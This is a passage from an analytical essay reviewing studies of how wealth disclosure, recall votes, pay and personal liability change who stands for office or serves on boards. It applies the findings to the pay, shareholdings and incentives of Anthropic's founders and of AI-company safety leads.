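The exits would be good news if the legislators who stayed were better at the job. Fisman and colleagues could not measure this directly, so they used election results. When the incumbent and the previous runner-up both ran again, the incumbent was 5.7 percentage points less likely to win before disclosure and 4.1 points more likely to win afterwards. The researchers took this as a sign that voters preferred the incumbents who remained.

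That would show that the rule selected more honest politicians only if voters knew about the disclosures and cared about them. In *Getting Rich Too Fast?*, Chauchard, Klašnja and Harish tested both in the state of Bihar. They showed 1,020 people profiles of invented politicians, with wealth, caste, party and other features assigned at random. People were less willing to vote for politicians who had become much richer in office, and thought them more corrupt and more prone to violence. In a second survey, however, most people did not know about the disclosures or what was in them.

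Voters also cared more about a politician's record in office than about wealth gained there, even suspicious wealth. Members of the state's largest caste tolerated very large gains in wealth by politicians from a party that campaigns mainly against caste inequality. According to Chauchard and colleagues, an Indian state legislator's declared wealth grows by about 350% on average over a five-year term, compared with 17% for an ordinary household, and many politicians who get rich quickly still win.

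Incumbents may therefore have started winning more often for reasons that have little to do with honesty. Those who stayed may have had the strongest local organisation or been the best at hiding money. Fisman and colleagues tested a version of the first explanation and found that legislators who had won narrowly were no more likely to leave than those who had won easily. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that those who stayed were better at hiding money.

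They also found that economic growth in a district stopped helping its incumbents once the rule applied, and suggest that voters had switched to the disclosures as a better source of information. That is hard to believe if people elsewhere knew as little about the disclosures as people in Bihar. If they knew more, the switch was still not clearly an improvement, because a legislator who is good for the local economy is also valuable.

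The Indian result depends on large gains in wealth looking suspicious. A legislator's salary cannot explain a tenfold rise in wealth, so a second disclosure form that shows one suggests wrongdoing in a way that the first form cannot. But the founders of an AI company are expected to become rich if it succeeds, so a list of their shareholdings, like the one in Anthropic's prospectus, exposes the wealth of all of them and does little to identify anyone who has behaved badly.

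### Russia: village councils and tax audits

The Russian evidence comes from much lower offices. Szakonyi (2021), in *Indecent Disclosures*, used data on 25,724 elections and found that a disclosure requirement cut the number of incumbents who stood again by about 25%, and the number of candidates whose past finances looked suspicious by 10%. The requirement deterred such candidates more where the media were freer and law enforcement was more capable.

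His design resembles the Indian one. The rule had covered full-time members of municipal councils since 2008 or 2009, but it reached part-time members, who are the majority, only in 2015, along with stricter penalties. Councils vote in different years, so some held their second election of the period before the change and others after it. In an earlier version of the study, Szakonyi's *Anti-Corruption Campaigns and Political Selection* (2018), which covers 25,286 elections, the change lowered his measure of part-time incumbents standing again by 6 to 7 percentage points. For full-time members, who were already covered, the fall was half as large or less, and mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

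The 2018 version used small entrepreneurs to represent candidates with something to hide, because in Russia they do much of their business in cash and often underreport their income. Their share of candidates fell by 0.6 to 0.8 of a percentage point, compared with a starting share of only 8% or 9% for businesspeople of all kinds. The share of company directors, Szakonyi's comparison group, fell by about half as much, and that fall could have been due to chance. The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

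Regional differences in tax audits provide a better test. The share of entrepreneurs fell by 1.7 percentage points in regions where audits were most common but hardly changed where they were less common, although candidates in both had to file the same forms. If the forms themselves had put entrepreneurs off, the share would have fallen everywhere, so the likelihood of being checked seems to have deterred them.

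### How many clean councillors left?

The headline figures show how many fewer incumbents stood again, but not whether those with something to hide were more likely to leave. Suppose 100 councillors would have stood again without the rule, 40 of them have something to hide, and the rule causes 25 to leave. If all 25 come from the 40, the share with something to hide drops from 40% to 20%. If a quarter of each group leaves, 15 clean councillors go along with 10 of the others, and the share stays at 40%.

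Quite a few of the people who left may well have been honest. About nine in ten of these councils were in rural settlements, the typical municipality had around 1,200 inhabitants, and there were fewer than two candidates for each seat. A part-time seat on such a council is probably not worth much to most members. The form, due every April, asks about income, spending, bank accounts, shares, property and vehicles. An honest schoolteacher might well give up her seat rather than fill it in.

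The two headline figures are also weak evidence that the rule drove out some people with nothing to hide. If it had driven out only people with something to hide, the number of suspicious candidates might be expected to fall at least as steeply as the number of incumbents, but it fell by 10% while the number of incumbents fell by 25%. The evidence is weak because suspicion is hard to measure, and a crude measure would make the true effect look smaller. Incumbents may also have had more to hide than other candidates, since they had had the chance to misuse their office. In the 2018 version, incumbents who stood again won about as often as before, so, unlike in India, there was no improvement in their results to suggest that voters thought better of them.

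In India, the runners-up showed that experienced candidates did not mind the form itself, but Russia has no comparable group. Some clean Russian councillors probably left, and perhaps many did. The evidence that suspicious people stayed away is convincing only where the authorities checked.

### Who does the checking

Szakonyi described the disclosure forms as a kind of personal audit in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *New Research on the Effect of Income and Asset Disclosures* (2021). The forms gave journalists ready-made data for investigations, and prosecutors could bring a case simply by showing that a form was false. Hundreds of legal actions against municipal deputies followed. According to Russia.Post's *Full (un-)disclosure*, most of the federal elite escaped scrutiny, while local members of the ruling party did not.

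Compromised people therefore continued to reach the national parliament. Szakonyi (2024), in *Corruption and Co-Optation in Autocracy*, used the disclosures to study how corrupt legislators behave. He gathered data on all 1,034 people who sat in the State Duma, the lower house, from 2007 to 2021, according to Political Science Now's *Corrupt politicians work less but support regime more*. Compromised deputies had shorter careers and were less likely to seek re-election. This doesn't necessarily mean that selection improved, because parties may have been rotating such people in and out quickly to avoid scandals, which would leave the chamber no cleaner. Corrupt members of the opposition protected themselves by voting with the government, which has a hold over deputies when only the authorities can use their secrets against them.

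In December 2025 the Duma voted to end the annual public declarations. A closed state system called Poseidon will track the income and property of officials and their close relatives in real time, according to The Moscow Times' *State Duma Votes to End Annual Financial Disclosures for Officials* (2025). Poseidon might well catch things that a yearly form would miss, but it also removes reporters and voters from the process.

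Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2010) studied whether it matters who can see politicians' disclosure forms. They collected the rules for members of parliament in 175 countries and found that 109 required some disclosure by law. They tried to obtain completed forms for the speaker and the first four members in alphabetical order, but succeeded in only 55 countries. In the average country with a disclosure requirement, the public could see less than 15% of the potentially useful information.

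Countries where the public could see politicians' financial disclosure forms had lower perceived corruption and better government. Confidential disclosure to parliament or an official had no such association. Disclosing what politicians owned, who paid them and where their interests conflicted was also more consistently associated with good government than disclosing their total income and wealth.

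Djankov and colleagues say these correlations cannot be read as causal. Richer countries, democracies and countries with a free press disclose more, and they would probably be less corrupt anyway. Denmark, Finland and Norway had only voluntary disclosure systems in 2008, but nobody would attribute their good government to the lack of a legal requirement. The study also does not cover who stands for office. A country could have lower corruption because disclosure changed its politicians' conduct, because it changed who they were, or because honest politicians were willing to pass disclosure laws.

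### Germany: disclosure as advertising

Germany made the opposite change to Russia's. From 2005, members of its federal parliament had to report their outside jobs and earnings confidentially to the parliament's president, and from 2007 the public could see them too. Some members had sued to stop publication, arguing that it violated their privacy and would make entrepreneurs and some other professionals less keen to stand. The Constitutional Court rejected the case in a split decision.

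*Outside Income as a Signal* (Neisser and Wehrhofer, 2026) compared the tax returns of federal members with those of state legislators, who did not have to disclose anything. After publication began, federal members' outside income rose 24%. The increase came mainly from self-employment and business, and probably from members on the political right. In a survey of 4,000 voters, those on the right saw politicians with high outside earnings as competent and hardworking, while those on the left thought they would represent them less well.

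Neisser and Wehrhofer interpret this as a change in behaviour, with politicians earning more because doing so had become a way to impress their own voters. They did not count candidates, so they did not test the claim about entrepreneurs. Still, one would not expect business income to rise if businesspeople had been leaving parliament.

Voters may also reward openness. In a study covering several countries, reported by the German science news service idw, people preferred politicians who disclosed large side incomes to those who disclosed nothing, even when the side income was one and a half times the official salary. Some people therefore gain from disclosure, which the simple model misses because it treats exposure only as a drawback. If a rule requires candidates to disclose something their supporters admire, it can attract people who look good on that measure, whether or not they are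 good at the job.

### Recall votes in Peru

Mayors in Peru faced harsher scrutiny than a disclosure form. Citizens could remove a mayor in the middle of a term if 25% of eligible voters signed a petition and a majority then voted for removal on a turnout of at least 50%. Recalls were meant to get rid of bad mayors, but defeated rivals often used them against the winners. In 2012, candidates who had lost the previous election were behind 22% of the recall votes, and the true figure was probably higher because some used front men. Enough unhappy voters were easy to find, since the average mayor elected in 2014 had won only 35% of the vote.

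In *Accountability, Political Capture, and Selection into Politics*, Artiles, Kleine-Rueschkamp and León-Ciliotta (2020) compared who stood for mayor at the next regular election in towns where a recall vote had narrowly succeeded and towns where it had narrowly failed. Such close results are nearly random, so the two groups of towns should have been alike in other respects.

After a successful recall, candidates had about half a year less education and were 22% less likely to have attended university. They had spent 0.4 fewer years as mayors, had less experience in the public sector, and were less likely to have held a post in a political party. In towns with an indigenous majority, they were also less representative of the local population. Almost all of the effect came from towns where a politician from the previous election had led the recall campaign, and the mayor's performance in office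 did not explain it.

Artiles and colleagues argue that potential candidates learned from the recall that they could lose the job however well they did it. A shorter expected term reduces the rewards of office, and people with good alternatives are the first to decide that running isn't worth the trouble. People in nearby towns seem to have learned the same lesson. In towns that had held no recall vote, the pool of candidates changed in a similar way if a town within two hours' travel had removed its mayor.

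Voters mostly made up for the weaker field by choosing its better-qualified candidates. The mayors they elected were only slightly less educated than those in the comparison towns, and the difference could have been due to chance. But the towns that had removed a mayor later spent less and collected less revenue. One possible reason is that the losing candidates, who would normally monitor the mayor, were also weaker.

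It is unknown whether recalls discouraged corrupt candidates. In theory, a shorter term gives politicians less time to steal but also less reason to behave well in the hope of re-election. Candidates' published CVs had spaces for convictions and wealth, but hardly anybody filled them in.

A recall in Peru resembles some of what leaders of AI companies face, though it is quite unlike a disclosure law. When Musk sued OpenAI, for example, a competitor was using a legitimate legal procedure. If able people learn from such cases that good conduct will not protect them, they have the same reason to avoid leading these companies that a well-educated Peruvian has to avoid running for office after a decent mayor is recalled.

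### Newspapers, threats and violence

Ordinary press coverage does not seem to deter candidates, and it may even encourage them to run. When the *Cincinnati Post* closed at the end of 2007, fewer people ran for municipal office in the Kentucky suburbs that had relied on it most, and incumbents became more likely to win. Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido's study of the closure covered only a small number of suburbs. A plausible explanation is that unknown challengers gain more from a local paper's publicity than they lose from its scrutiny.

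The press also affects how much difference a disclosure rule makes, though the evidence is mixed on the direction. In Russia, freer media made the rule a stronger deterrent to candidates with suspicious finances. In India, Fisman and colleagues found that the rule had less effect in states where more people read newspapers, although the result was only marginally significant. Both findings could be true, because a disclosure form gives reporters something to work with but adds little where they have already found out most of what it contains.

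Violence is the harshest form of exposure, and politicians can face it whether or not they have done anything wrong. Gianmarco Daniele found that after organised criminals attacked politicians in Italy, the politicians elected in the affected places had less education. In Sandra Håkansson's surveys of Swedish local politicians, women in top posts, such as mayor, faced more threats and violence than men in the same posts. A rule or campaign that makes leaders easier to find and to hate could therefore change the mix of candidates in ways nobody intended.

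Disclosure can put well-off politicians in danger. Djankov and colleagues point out that privacy protects them from robbery and kidnapping, and that this protection might bring more qualified people into politics. The danger comes from details such as addresses and the names of family members. These rarely reveal a conflict of interest, so a disclosure rule can usually leave them out.

### Which people left, and what anyone measured

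| Kind of scrutiny | Who left or stayed away | Group that barely changed | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth statements, India | Incumbents, once gains in office became visible | Runners-up | Incumbents who stayed won more often |
| Abolition of large banknotes, India | Incumbents in states that voted afterwards | Runners-up | None |
| Wealth statements, Russia | Part-time incumbents, and small entrepreneurs where audits were common | Entrepreneurs where audits were rare | Suspicious finances, with small business as a stand-in in the 2018 version |
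| Recall votes, Peru | Educated and experienced candidates | Members of national parties | Education, experience and local spending |
| Attacks by organised crime, Italy | Educated politicians | Not known | Education |

The scrutiny that removed suspect people revealed something an honest person would seldom need to hide, such as an unexplained fortune, and somebody outside the politician's control could check it. The scrutiny that drove away able people could affect anyone, however they behaved. Russia's forms had some of both, since they frightened entrepreneurs where the tax inspectors were active and inconvenienced everybody else.

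These studies mostly measure ability by education or experience, because candidates list those on their CVs. Both are reasonable signs that someone has good jobs available elsewhere, so they help to show who leaves when a post becomes less attractive. They are poor signs of whether someone would delay a profitable product because of a worrying test result. No study here measured caution, willingness to admit a mistake, or any other trait that would separate a careful leader of an AI company from a careless one. Honesty was measured only indirectly, through wealth that a politician could not easily explain.

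## How does pay, and publishing it, change who comes forward?

A board can offer more pay to make up for public exposure, but this helps only if the extra money attracts the people the board wants. Economists have tested this mainly on politicians, whose pay sometimes jumps for reasons unrelated to how good they are.

### Town councillors, mayors and field agents

In 2000 Brazil capped town councillors' pay according to population. A town of up to 10,000 people could pay at most 20% of a state legislator's salary, and a slightly larger one could pay up to 30%. The cap rose in further steps to 75% for cities of more than 500,000. A town of 10,100 people is much like a town of 9,900, so if it attracts different councillors, pay is the likely reason. Ferraz and Finan (2009) used these thresholds in *Motivating Politicians* to study about 5,000 municipalities and everyone who stood in the 2004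 elections. Towns just above the first threshold paid councillors 21% more than those just below it.

Ferraz and Finan estimated that a 50% pay rise brought 0.72 more candidates for each council seat, where the average was 6.1. Candidates had 0.31 more years of schooling, and the winners had 0.47 more, where the average was 9.7 years. The better-paid councils also submitted about 25% more bills.

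Higher pay could have led to more bills by attracting more capable councillors, or by making the same sort of councillors work harder to keep a better-paid job. When Ferraz and Finan adjusted for councillors' education and other visible traits, the effect of pay on the number of bills hardly shrank. They concluded that attracting more capable councillors could not be the whole explanation.

In Italy, it is easier to separate pay's effect on who runs for office from its effect on how they govern. Mayors' pay there jumps at 5,000 inhabitants, and second-term mayors cannot run again, so any effect of pay on them can't come from the hope of re-election. Gagliarducci and Nannicini (2013), in *Do Better Paid Politicians Perform Better?*, used these rules to study all Italian municipal governments from 1993 to 2001. Higher pay attracted more educated candidates, and better-paid mayors ran smaller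 and more efficient administrations, mostly because higher pay had changed who became mayor.

In 2011, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi ran an experiment in Mexico while the government was hiring agents to work on community development in poor municipalities. Some recruitment sites, chosen at random, advertised 5,000 pesos a month and the others 3,750. *Rewards from public office and selection of politicians by parties* (Cerina and Deidda, 2016) reports that the higher salary drew smarter applicants with better personality traits and higher earnings in their existing work. They were no less inclined towards public service. Higher offers also helped to fill posts in places where people were reluctant to work. This is some evidence that money can make up for an unattractive post, although the drawback in this case was location, not publicity.

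### The European Parliament

Until 2009, each member of the European Parliament earned the same as a member of their own country's parliament. In 2004 that meant €144,084 a year for an Italian and €10,080 for a Hungarian. A reform in 2009 gave almost everyone about €90,000. *Labor Supply of Politicians* (Fisman, Harmon and colleagues, 2014) compared countries where pay rose a lot with countries where it rose little or fell.

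Doubling a member's salary raised the chance that they would stand again by 23 percentage points, from an average of 57%. But it also lowered the share of elected members who had attended one of the world's top 500 universities by 4.5 percentage points, or about 15%. Pay had less effect on whether members from those universities stood again, so a pay rise mostly retained members who hadn't attended one. Fisman and colleagues found no clear effect on members' attendance or on how much legislative work they did.

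That result fits Besley's worry that a pay rise can worsen the mix of candidates. It also complicates the idea that able people are the first to leave when a post gets worse. Ferraz and Finan cite a simulation by Michael Keane and Antonio Merlo in which a 20% pay cut shortened careers in the US Congress by 14% and drove out skilled members disproportionately. If exposure works like a pay cut, the simulation suggests that it would push more skilled members out of Congress, whereas the European result suggests that graduates of good universities would be the least put off.

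### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure quality. The average Brazilian councillor had not finished high school, so another year of schooling may well have helped councillors read a budget. Attending a top-500 university is a much weaker sign of ability among European politicians. Thomas Braendle studied the same European reform and found no significant effect on members' formal education, occupations or political experience. His margins of error were wide enough to allow for a substantial decline, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other.

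The size of the pay change probably matters too. Crossing the first Brazilian threshold raised pay by about a fifth, which might persuade a lawyer to give up some evenings for the council. Hungarian members of the European Parliament got a ninefold rise, which must have made the seat far better paid than any other job open to many of them and given them a strong reason to keep it. A small rise may therefore attract people who have good alternatives, while a huge one encourages people to stay because they have no comparable option, though no study has tested this directly.

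In many European countries, parties decide who stands on their lists and in what order. Cerina and Deidda model a party that can see how able its members are, while voters get only a noisy signal. Unskilled members have worse options outside politics, so they will do more for the party in return for a seat. Higher pay attracts skilled people, which threatens the unskilled members' chances. The party responds by making it harder for voters to judge its candidates. If this is easy to do, or voters know little to begin with, the quality of politicians can fall as pay rises.

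Cerina and Deidda use this to explain why pay rises have tended to bring better people into local government, where voters may know the candidates, but have had mixed results at higher levels. In the Finnish parliament, for example, a rise brought in more educated women but made no difference among men. The explanation is plausible but hard to check, because local and national politics differ in many other ways.

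A company board also decides who gets the job, and it knows more about the candidates than outsiders do. If the directors want an executive who will be grateful and easy to manage, a higher salary gives them more candidates to choose from but doesn't make them choose well.

### Does money drive out people who care about the work?

New Hampshire pays its state legislators $100 a year, on the theory that low pay attracts committed citizens. People who go into AI safety because they fear a catastrophe might distrust an offer of very high pay, or be outnumbered by applicants who came for the money. Two experiments with health workers in Africa tested whether higher pay has these kinds of effects.

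Erika Deserranno worked in Uganda with the charity BRAC, which was recruiting villagers to promote health and sell basic health products. Because the job was new to these villages and its earnings varied, she could truthfully advertise higher expected earnings in some places than in others. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) reports that the promise of higher earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged the most socially motivated people from applying. Villagers took high pay as a sign that the job did less for the community. This also affected results, because the socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

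The effect depended on people knowing little about the job and so drawing conclusions from the pay. Candidates to lead safety at a frontier AI company know a good deal more, because they have read the company's published framework and probably have friends on the team. They should therefore infer less from a high salary, and it might even reassure them that the company takes the post seriously.

In Zambia, Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues varied the recruitment posters for a new national health post. Some posters stressed career prospects and others stressed service to the community, but the pay was the same. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), they found that the career posters attracted less public-spirited applicants on average, but only among the less talented. The additional talented applicants were as public-spirited as those who answered the community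 posters, and the selection panels hired from these talented applicants. The people hired through the career posters made more household visits, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25% lower.

Rewards can lower the average quality of applicants without lowering the quality of the person hired, provided that the people hiring can recognise talent and care about the right things. It is reasonable to expect this for a safety post if they understand safety work, but less reasonable if they mainly want someone who will get products through review on schedule.

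### When pay becomes public

In July 2010 the *Los Angeles Times* revealed that Bell, a small and fairly poor city in California, paid its city manager nearly $800,000 a year. The state then required all its cities to put salaries online. Many already did, which gave the economist Alexandre Mas a comparison group. In *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (2017), he found that top managers in cities publishing salaries for the first time lost about 7% of their pay on average and became 75% more likely to quit. If 8 in 100 managers would normally quit in a year, that increase would make it 14.

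Pay cuts were larger where managers' pay was high, but not where it was high for that kind of city. A manager who earned a big salary for running a big, complicated city was apparently as likely to have her pay cut as one who had talked a small town into overpaying him. Mas concluded that the public simply dislikes high pay, and that the cuts had little to do with better accountability. The quit rate does not show whether the better managers left, or whether those who quit minded the lost money more than the publicity.

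Like the hired executives of an AI company, city managers are appointed professionals who can take their skills elsewhere. But they answer to taxpayers, and shareholders seem to react differently to published pay. Mas also studied the 1934 American law that made listed companies disclose executive pay, and found that it did not lower chief executives' pay overall, though there was some sign of restraint at the very top. Brandon Gipper found that pay rose after regulators began requiring fuller explanations of it in late 2006. A likely reason is that boards use the disclosures to see what rivals pay, and few want low pay to suggest that their own chief executive is below average.

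Publishing pay at a listed AI company is therefore more likely to raise a hired leader's pay than to cut it, which would partly compensate for the exposure. The company studies measured pay, though, not who accepted or declined the jobs.

### What Anthropic's founders earn and own

Dario Amodei received $18 million in 2025, according to KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters report based on the company's draft prospectus. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, received $16.4 million. In July 2026 the company doubled each of their salaries to $1.4 million. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) lists their 2025 pay as $654,167 in salary and about $13 million in stock and options. That leaves more than $4 million of Dario Amodei's total unexplained, unless the reports count the awards differently.

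The difference hardly matters next to the value of the shares they already own. Press estimates of each founder's stake range from about $14 billion to $30 billion, mostly because they use different share prices. Lichtenberg reports that Dario Amodei had 240,637,980 shares in the October filing. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 in November, which makes his stake worth just under $20 billion.

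| Share price used | Price | Dario Amodei's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Last private funding round | $58.90 | $14.2 billion |
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $20.0 billion |
| Close on the first day of trading | $97.17 | $23.4 billion |
| Price implied by a $2 trillion valuation | About $118 | $28.4 billion |

At the offer price, the seven founders' stakes ranged from $19.2 billion for Sam McCandlish to $20.3 billion for Tom Brown. These figures overstate the founders' wealth because they include about 2.2 million options each without subtracting the cost of exercising them, which the filing's ownership table does not give. Even if the options were worthless, the error would be less than 1%. Each founder also sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, for roughly $280 million.

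No plausible change to Amodei's annual pay, or publicity about it, could matter much to him financially. A 1% change in Anthropic's share price is worth about $200 million to him, or 11 times what he received in 2025. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at about $97 and were down to about $85 the following afternoon. He lost nearly $3 billion on paper in that time.

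New pay also does little to keep him in the post. In 2026 Anthropic granted him about 2.9 million restricted stock units, which turn into shares in quarterly instalments as long as he stays at the company. At the offer price, they were worth about $244 million, or 1.2% of the value of his existing stake, which he would keep if he left. Courtney Yu of Equilar, a firm that collects data on executive pay, told Reuters that founders can typically "just live off the wealth of the equity they already own". Elon Musk took $54,080 as chief executive of SpaceX in 2025, and Sam Altman's pay for 2023 was $76,001, according to the tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit.

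All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares in the company to charitable causes, though the pledges are not legally binding. If Amodei keeps his, he will be left with shares worth about $4 billion at the offer price, and a 1% move in the share price will still change their value by more than twice his 2025 pay. He may also care about the value of the shares he gives away, since a higher price would fund more charitable work, such as buying malaria nets. The pledges are some evidence that the founders want things other than personal wealth, but they don't remove the founders' financial interest in the company's success. Because the pledges are public, reporters can at least check in ten years whether the founders kept them.

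### Pay for hired executives and safety leads

Somebody hired to succeed a founder starts without a $20 billion stake, so the pay the board offers matters far more, and it can be very large. Clayton Magouyrk, a co-chief executive of Oracle, earned $627.5 million in 2025. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, earned $720,250 that year, but he had received options on 1.4 million shares when he joined in 2024. The options were probably worth more than $100 million at the offer price.

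Companies can also pay to reduce the exposure itself. Alphabet reported $10.9 million in pay for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in 2025, including $8.8 million for personal security, which it attributed to his "significant public profile". A candidate who fears for her family might value guards more than another few million dollars. But disclosure rules count the guards as pay, so a company that protects its chief executive well will appear to be paying them lavishly.

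Much less is public about what safety leads are paid. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares, and Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful. California requires employers to state the salary range in job advertisements but not the value of any shares, which can easily exceed the salary at these companies. The *Wall Street Journal* estimated that OpenAI's stock awards for 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

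Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other share awards, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. At the offer price these were worth about $235 billion, or some $44 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. That average is misleading because early staff hold far more than recent recruits and some awards may belong to people who have left. Even so, an experienced safety lead there is likely to be very rich. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who became Anthropic's responsible scaling officer in 2024, held shares worth $20.1 billion at the offer price. A safety lead with that much stock would lose about $200 million if delaying a release lowered the share price by 1%.

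The shares a hired safety lead would lose by resigning may matter more than those she already owns. Suppose a company gives a new safety lead $8 million in shares that vest, or become hers to keep, in equal instalments over four years. If she resigns after one year, she keeps $2 million and gives up $6 million. If the share price has tripled by then, she keeps $6 million and gives up $18 million. Resigning is therefore most expensive when the company is doing best, which may also be when its models are most capable and her objections matter most.

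Vested shares have the opposite effect, because someone with $6 million in the bank can afford to lose her job. Before a company is listed, though, those shares are hard to sell, so this independence is mostly theoretical. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. The listing probably made it easier for long-serving staff to leave, while recent recruits, with most of their shares yet to vest, have more reason to wait.

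Unvested shares also discourage people from leaving in protest more than from leaving for a competitor. A rival that wants to hire a safety lead can compensate her for the shares she gives up, but nobody makes the same offer to someone who leaves the industry to warn the public about it. Unvested shares will therefore tend to retain people who are willing to stay quiet until their next shares vest.

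Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the promise never to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him vested shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. His case shows that some people are willing to risk a fortune for their convictions, but those who signed had promised not to talk about it, so we can't tell how common his choice was.

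## What happened when executives, risk officers and scientists faced disclosure and personal liability?

Company directors, bank executives, security chiefs, government scientists and university presidents are closer comparisons for the leaders of an AI company than politicians are. A safety lead isn't elected, and an employer who badly wants a particular person can offer more money or better insurance. Most of the rules these closer groups faced went beyond disclosure and made people answer personally for failures, or give up income they were used to.

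### American directors after Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts, also changed the job of an outside director. The act and new stock-exchange rules required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The audit committee, which oversees the accounts, could include only independent directors who could read a balance sheet. Directors' legal duties stayed much the same, but investors had longer to sue them, and the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, rose from $437 million in 2002 to $776 million in 2003. In January 2005 former directors of Enron and WorldCom, whose frauds had prompted the law, agreed to pay part of two settlements with their own money, which outside directors had almost never had to do.

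*The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2008) covers more than 8,000 companies from 1989 to 2005. Median pay per director rose by more than $38,000, or over 50%, between 2001 and 2004, while chief executives' pay rose by 24%. Audit committees met more than twice as often as before. In a small sample of companies that published the figure, the median premium for insuring directors and officers against lawsuits rose by more than 150%.

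Pay may have risen because people were reluctant to serve, but the law also made companies hire more outside directors, which would have raised pay even if nobody minded serving. Boards grew by 8.4% from 2001 to 2005, after shrinking for twelve years, so demand clearly rose. Linck and colleagues think supply fell as well, but acknowledge that they can't separate the two changes.

The backgrounds of directors say more about who became reluctant. These are the shares of directors of each kind in a sample of mostly larger companies:

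| Background | 1998 | 2001 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting executives | 54.7% | 50.8% | 36.8% |
| Retired executives and people over 70 | 19.9% | 24.4% | 29.2% |
| Finance | 5.6% | 10.5% | 12.8% |
| Lawyers and consultants | 4.9% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| Academics | 4.2% | 4.0% | 4.9% |

Sitting executives have little spare time and a reputation to lose, so one would expect them to be the first to turn down a board seat that carries more risk and more work. Retired executives have the same knowledge and more time. The shift began before the law but sped up afterwards. The share of sitting executives fell by 3.9 percentage points in the three years to 2001 and by 8.6 points in the three years after that. Some of the change also reflects demand from companies, since the rules called for people who understood accounts.

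*The Impact of Governance Reform on Board Functioning* cites a finding by Chen and Moers that people who had never been independent directors largely filled the vacant board seats. That finding does not show whether the newcomers were good directors. Linck and colleagues measured occupations, pay and meetings, and they draw no conclusion about whether boards got better or worse.

Companies did not have to comply if one person or group held more than half the votes, so founder control can exempt an AI company from such rules. Linck and colleagues used these exempt companies as a comparison group and found that the share of outsiders on the board rose about 4.5 percentage points more where the rules applied. Anthropic's founders hold a narrow majority on general matters, but the company might not qualify because today's exemption depends on votes for electing directors, and a trust can appoint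 most of Anthropic's board.

### Indian directors and unlimited liability

American directors had insurance and rising pay to cushion them, but India introduced personal liability without much of either. In 2009 a huge accounting fraud came to light at Satyam, a technology company, and independent directors across India resigned because they feared the courts would hold them responsible for frauds at their own companies. The government first reassured them that they weren't liable, but the Companies Act of 2013, which applied from April 2014, made independent directors personally liable for wrongdoing that happened with their knowledge and consent, or where they "had not acted diligently". Courts have since frozen directors' personal assets and rejected the defence that they had no part in daily operations. Insurance typically doesn't cover criminal or regulatory penalties, and Indian rules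 cap directors' pay.

Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, followed the boards of companies on India's main stock exchange. In the year before the liability law took effect, 10.2% of independent directors left, compared with 13.9% in the first year under it. The increase came from people resigning before their terms were up. The rate fell to 8.6% the following year. Executives on the same boards, who were already liable before the law, were not significantly more likely to leave.

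An extra 3.7 departures for every 100 directors is roughly one more resignation for every six boards. The effect ended after a year, much as with the Indian legislators who had to disclose their wealth. But the directors who left were more likely than before to give up all their independent board seats at once, and less likely to accept another one later.

Departures rose more where directors had more to fear. They rose by an additional 3.7 percentage points at companies with a history of breaking the exchange's rules and by an additional 3.4 points in industries with a reputation for corruption. They also rose more at companies that outsiders find hard to assess, such as those that do a lot of research, where directors could most easily miss a problem and be held responsible for it. Among the 200 largest companies, for which there are data on pay, the rise came from those that paid their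 directors poorly. This is decent evidence that higher pay can at least partly make up for liability.

Unlike most of the studies of politicians, this one measures diligence, because Indian companies report how many board meetings each director attends. The law made directors who had missed at least a quarter of their meetings 5.8 percentage points more likely to leave. Those who stayed attended more often, although their meeting fees had also gone up.

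The law also pushed out experts. Directors with degrees in accounting, finance or law had been less likely than others to leave before it passed, and became more likely to leave afterward. So did academics. The increase was 6.7 percentage points for directors with doctorates. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen suspect that such people had reputations to protect. Their replacements had similar qualifications, but investors seem to have thought less of them. Replacing one independent director with another had a net effect on a company's share price of about zero before the law and -1.15% after it, though the difference is only marginally significant. Share price also measures value to shareholders, who may not want the most watchful director.

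The law took effect alongside several others, including requirements that companies appoint at least one woman to the board and that nobody sit on more than seven boards. The result held when the researchers excluded the companies and directors these rules affected. But the liability law applied to every company from the same date, so they couldn't compare boards that were subject to it with boards that weren't.

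The closest parallel at AI companies is with outside directors, who oversee technical work they can't easily check. A safety lead sees far more of that work, but she too may have to answer for whatever a fast-moving research company does next.

### Named responsibility in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The commission wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Its complaint led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to insurers since December 2018. The regime is the closest large experiment to what a law about named leaders of AI companies might look like.

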